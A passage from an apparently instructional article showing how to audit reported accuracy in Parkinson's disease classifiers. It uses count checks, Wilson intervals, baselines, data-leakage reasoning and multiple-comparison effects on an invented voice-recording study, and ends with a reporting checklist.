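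The count also shows that the team almost certainly split the data by recording, not by person. Everyone in this collection made six or seven recordings, and 195 is 32 × 6 + 3, so exactly three people made seven. A fifth of the 32 people is six or seven people, who would supply 36 to 39 or 42 to 45 recordings. Of these sizes, only 39 can give 94.9%, and six people supply 39 recordings only if they include all three who made seven. A random draw of six people includes all three about once in 250 times.

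Sensitivity and specificity allow another check. Suppose the full paper gives 96.6% and 90.0%. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the share of sick and healthy cases, so it has to lie between them. The share of sick cases is then

(accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity) = (0.949 − 0.900) / (0.966 − 0.900) = 0.74.

A test set of 29 recordings from sick people and 10 from healthy people fits a reported sensitivity of 96.6% (28 of 29) and specificity of 90.0% (9 of 10).

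Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example that fails this check. A test set has 50 sick and 150 healthy people, and the reported sensitivity is 84.00%, the specificity 94.00% and the accuracy 91.33%. The sensitivity and specificity correspond to 42 and 141 correct labels, or 183 of 200, which is an accuracy of 91.50%. No whole-number counts for this test set give all three reported percentages.

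*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this kind of check into a general method, which the free program *mlscorecheck* (2023) carries out. A user enters the scores, their rounding and a description of the experiment. The description matters because averages over cross-validation folds may not match any single table of counts. Baygin and colleagues wrongly found an inconsistency when they tested such averages as if they came from one test set.

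### Step 2: calculate the interval

The Wilson interval gives a range for the true accuracy. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of test cases and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 37/39 and n = 39, the interval runs from 83.1% to 98.6%, with its midpoint at 90.8%. It contains every true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed 94.9%, where the standard deviation is calculated from that true accuracy. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 88% to 102%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

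The Wilson interval formula assumes that test cases are independent, but several recordings of one person are not. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 700 recorded segments from ten people, in which the accuracy over all segments was 85.7%. The Wilson interval ran from 83% to 88%, but resampling whole people gave an interval of 68% to 92%.

The correction depends on how many people are in the test set. A random fifth of the voice recordings, 39 in all, comes from about 24 people, of whom about six are healthy, and the interval becomes only a little wider. If the 39 recordings came from six people, the interval would be much wider. With an average of m recordings per person and a correlation of ρ between the errors on one person's recordings, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Six people would give m = 6.5, and with an assumed ρ of 0.5 the factor would be 3.75, making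 the 39 recordings equivalent to about ten independent ones. The Wilson interval would then run from 66% to 99%.

### Step 3: compare with always answering "diseased"

A program that calls every recording diseased is right for 29 of the 39 test recordings, or 74%. *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson’s Disease Screening via Joint Transfer Function–Feature–Classifier–Ensemble Selection* reports that 147 of the 195 recordings in the whole collection come from patients, so the same program would be right for 75.4% of them. That paper counts 31 people in the dataset instead of 32, so basic counts of a public dataset can differ between papers.

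The classifier labelled eight more recordings correctly than a program that always answers "diseased". The lower limit of the classifier's Wilson interval is 83%, above the program's 74% accuracy, so the classifier passes this test for now. The same comparison is also needed for other metrics, because the program gets an F1 score of 0.85 on these 39 recordings, which could look good on its own.

When few people are sick, the same accuracy can be lower than the baseline of calling everybody healthy. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, one person in 100 is sick and a screening model is 94.9% accurate, but the baseline would be 99.0% accurate.

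### Step 4: find out what the team split and what it chose first

The counts from step 1 indicate that the team split the data by recording, so most test recordings come from people who also have recordings in the training data. In this same collection, splitting by recording instead of by person raised the AUC by almost 0.2.

High accuracies in earlier papers on the same collection do not help confirm a claim, because many of those papers may have the same fault. *Detecting Parkinson’s disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* lists published accuracies from 91.4% to 100% on the collection, but those studies did not state that they had kept each person's recordings on the same side of the train-test split. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson’s Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* reports 84.7% with a split by person and notes that splits by recording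 often give more than 95%.

The order of the steps matters as much as the split, since selecting features using all participants, including those in the test set, can give near-perfect scores even on pure noise. If the methods section describes feature selection before it mentions the test set, the reader should check whether it says that selection used only the training data. The voice collection has only 22 acoustic features, so selecting features before the split would inflate accuracy less there, but the invented abstract doesn't include enough information to estimate the effect.

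### Step 5: count the attempts

The team tested eight classifiers on the same 39 recordings and reported the best result. The reader can calculate how much luck adds to that score. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give the formula for m equally good classifiers with independent errors: the chance that none gets more than x cases right is the chance that a single classifier gets at most x right, raised to the power of m.

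Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the table covers two situations for eight equally good classifiers and 39 test recordings. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, all eight classifiers give the same answer on 20 recordings and make independent errors on the other 19, which makes the correlation between their errors about 0.5. The figures are exact binomial calculations.

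| True accuracy of all eight | Average best score, errors partly shared | Average best score, errors independent | Chance that one given classifier gets 37 or more right | Chance that at least one of eight does, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 5% | 36% |
| 88% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 14% | 69% |
| 91% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 31% | 95% |

Eight classifiers that each have a true accuracy of 88% would be expected to produce a best score of about 94.9% if their errors are independent. If they share about half their errors, a true accuracy of 91% would be expected to produce the same best score. The best score would then overstate true accuracy by 4 to 7 points. For comparison, Møllersen and Holsbø derive a correlation of 0.36 from published figures on how often image classifiers agree. The overstatement would be smaller if the top-scoring classifier really was more accurate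 than the other seven.

Choosing the best of eight classifiers also lowers the bottom of the interval. If the eight were independent and each had a true accuracy of 77%, there would still be about a 2.5% chance that the best one scored 37 or more. The lower limit therefore falls from 83% to about 77%, only three points above the accuracy of always answering "diseased".

The abstract does not give the number of seeds. If the team also tried five seeds for each classifier, it made 40 attempts. With a true accuracy of 85%, the chance of getting 37 correct at least once would be about 90% if the attempts were independent. The real chance is lower because splits of the same recordings overlap. Without the number of seeds, a reader cannot calculate how much choosing the best result raised the reported accuracy.

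### Step 6: look for larger studies and other patients

Arora and Tsanas (2021), in *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech*, analysed the same kind of recording, a sustained "aaah", from 1,078 people with Parkinson's disease and 5,453 without. Their model had a balanced accuracy of 66.3% on 8,942 recordings not used to build it. Its plain accuracy, calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity, was about 67%, while labelling every recording healthy would have been 94.6% accurate.

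The comparison with the invented study is not entirely fair. The participants phoned in from home and reported their own diagnoses, and a telephone line removes the high frequencies that some voice measures need. Arora and Tsanas had previously reported more than 98% on recordings made under controlled conditions. In the telephone study, however, they randomly selected recordings rather than people, so some speakers were probably in both the training and test sets, and even 66.3% may be slightly too high for new people.

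Recording conditions may explain much of these gaps. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) tested speech models for Parkinson's disease on new data. Balanced accuracy fell by 1.9 points on repeated recordings of the same speakers, by 12.5 points when the recording conditions changed, and by 16.3 points on a different speech dataset. Readers can also look for results on a shared benchmark, such as the one in *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which uses different speakers for training and testing.

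### What remains of the 94.9%

Some faults in the invented study lower its claim by an amount a reader can calculate, and others leave no number to correct.

| Fault | What a reader can calculate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only 39 test recordings | Wilson interval | 83% to 99% |
| Three quarters of the recordings are from patients | Score for always answering "diseased" | 74% |
| Best of eight on the test set | Expected lift | True accuracy nearer 88% to 91%, lower limit about 77% |
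| Unknown number of seeds | Nothing without the number | A further lift of unknown size |
| Recordings split at random | Nothing | No estimate for new people |
| Features possibly chosen on all the data | Nothing | No estimate if it happened |

The figure of 88% to 91% applies to new recordings of the same 32 people. A reader cannot estimate the accuracy for new people by subtracting a standard amount, because the size of the leak depends on how recognisable each person is, how many recordings each made and how flexible the model is. In the datasets described earlier, splitting by record raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.2. The abstract therefore has no estimate that a clinic could use, since a clinic would see new people. A reader short of time can begin with step 4, because the other calculations matter little when the split is wrong.

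### An abstract that survives

This abstract is invented too:

> We recorded finger tapping and walking with a phone in 600 people at three hospitals, 300 with Parkinson's disease diagnosed by a neurologist and 300 healthy. Before any processing we set aside 120 people, 60 from each group. We chose one of eight pipelines by five-fold cross-validation on the other 480 people and tested it once on the 120. It classified 102 of them correctly (85.0%), with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 86.7%. At a fourth hospital, where we tested it on 50 people with Parkinson's and 50 without, it classified 79 of the 100 correctly.

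1. The counts fit. A sensitivity of 83.3% is 50 of 60, a specificity of 86.7% is 52 of 60, and the sum is 102.
2. The Wilson interval for 102 of 120 runs from 78% to 90%. It needs no correction for repeated recordings because each person counts once.
3. Always answering "diseased" would score 50%, far below the interval.
4. The team split people, and it did so before any processing.
5. It compared eight pipelines, but only on the training people. The winner's cross-validated score is probably a little too high, but the 85% is not, because the team used the 120 people once.
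6. The fourth hospital gives 79%, with an interval of 70% to 86%. The six-point drop has a standard error of about five points, so the true drop could be zero or as much as 16 points.

The claimed accuracy of about 85% applies to people like those in the study. Everyone without Parkinson's disease was healthy, so the study did not test whether the method can tell the disease from other causes of tremor. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the reader can adjust for a different mix of patients. For example, if one person in ten had the disease, about 41% of positive results would be correct.

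*CheckPD App Smartphone Motor Time-Series Modeling for Parkinson Disease Case-Control Discrimination* (Win and Bhidayasiri, 2026) comes close to this standard. The study included 679 people and split them by person before cutting the phone data into segments. The abstract gives the count, 77 of 90 held-out people classified correctly, so the Wilson interval is 77% to 91%. Win and Bhidayasiri conclude that the results do not establish diagnostic validity. Step 5 still lowers the accuracy estimate somewhat, because the 77 comes from the most accurate of several model combinations evaluated on the same 90 people.

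### Five facts that make a claim checkable

Authors could spare readers most of this detective work with a few additions:

- **Counts.** The numbers of sick and healthy people in the test set, and how many of each the model classified correctly. Steps 1 to 3 then take a minute.
- **Seeds.** How many random splits the team tried, how it chose the one it reported, and the range of results.
- **Grouping.** Whether the team split people, recordings or hospitals, and how many people were on each side.
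- **Pipeline order.** Which steps came before the split and which data each used, including how many models the team compared and on which patients.
- **Predictions for each patient.** A file with an anonymous number for each person, the diagnosis, the model's score and the fold.

The prediction file is the most useful of the five. Baygin and colleagues include such a file, or a full table of correct and incorrect labels, in their reporting checklist. With the file, a reader can also recalculate the AUC, try another threshold, resample by person to get a valid confidence interval, and compare two models on the same patients. The authors still have to report any discarded seeds and whether they selected features before splitting the data, because the file doesn't show either. For the voice recordings, the file would have 39 rows, and a reader could see how many people they came from.
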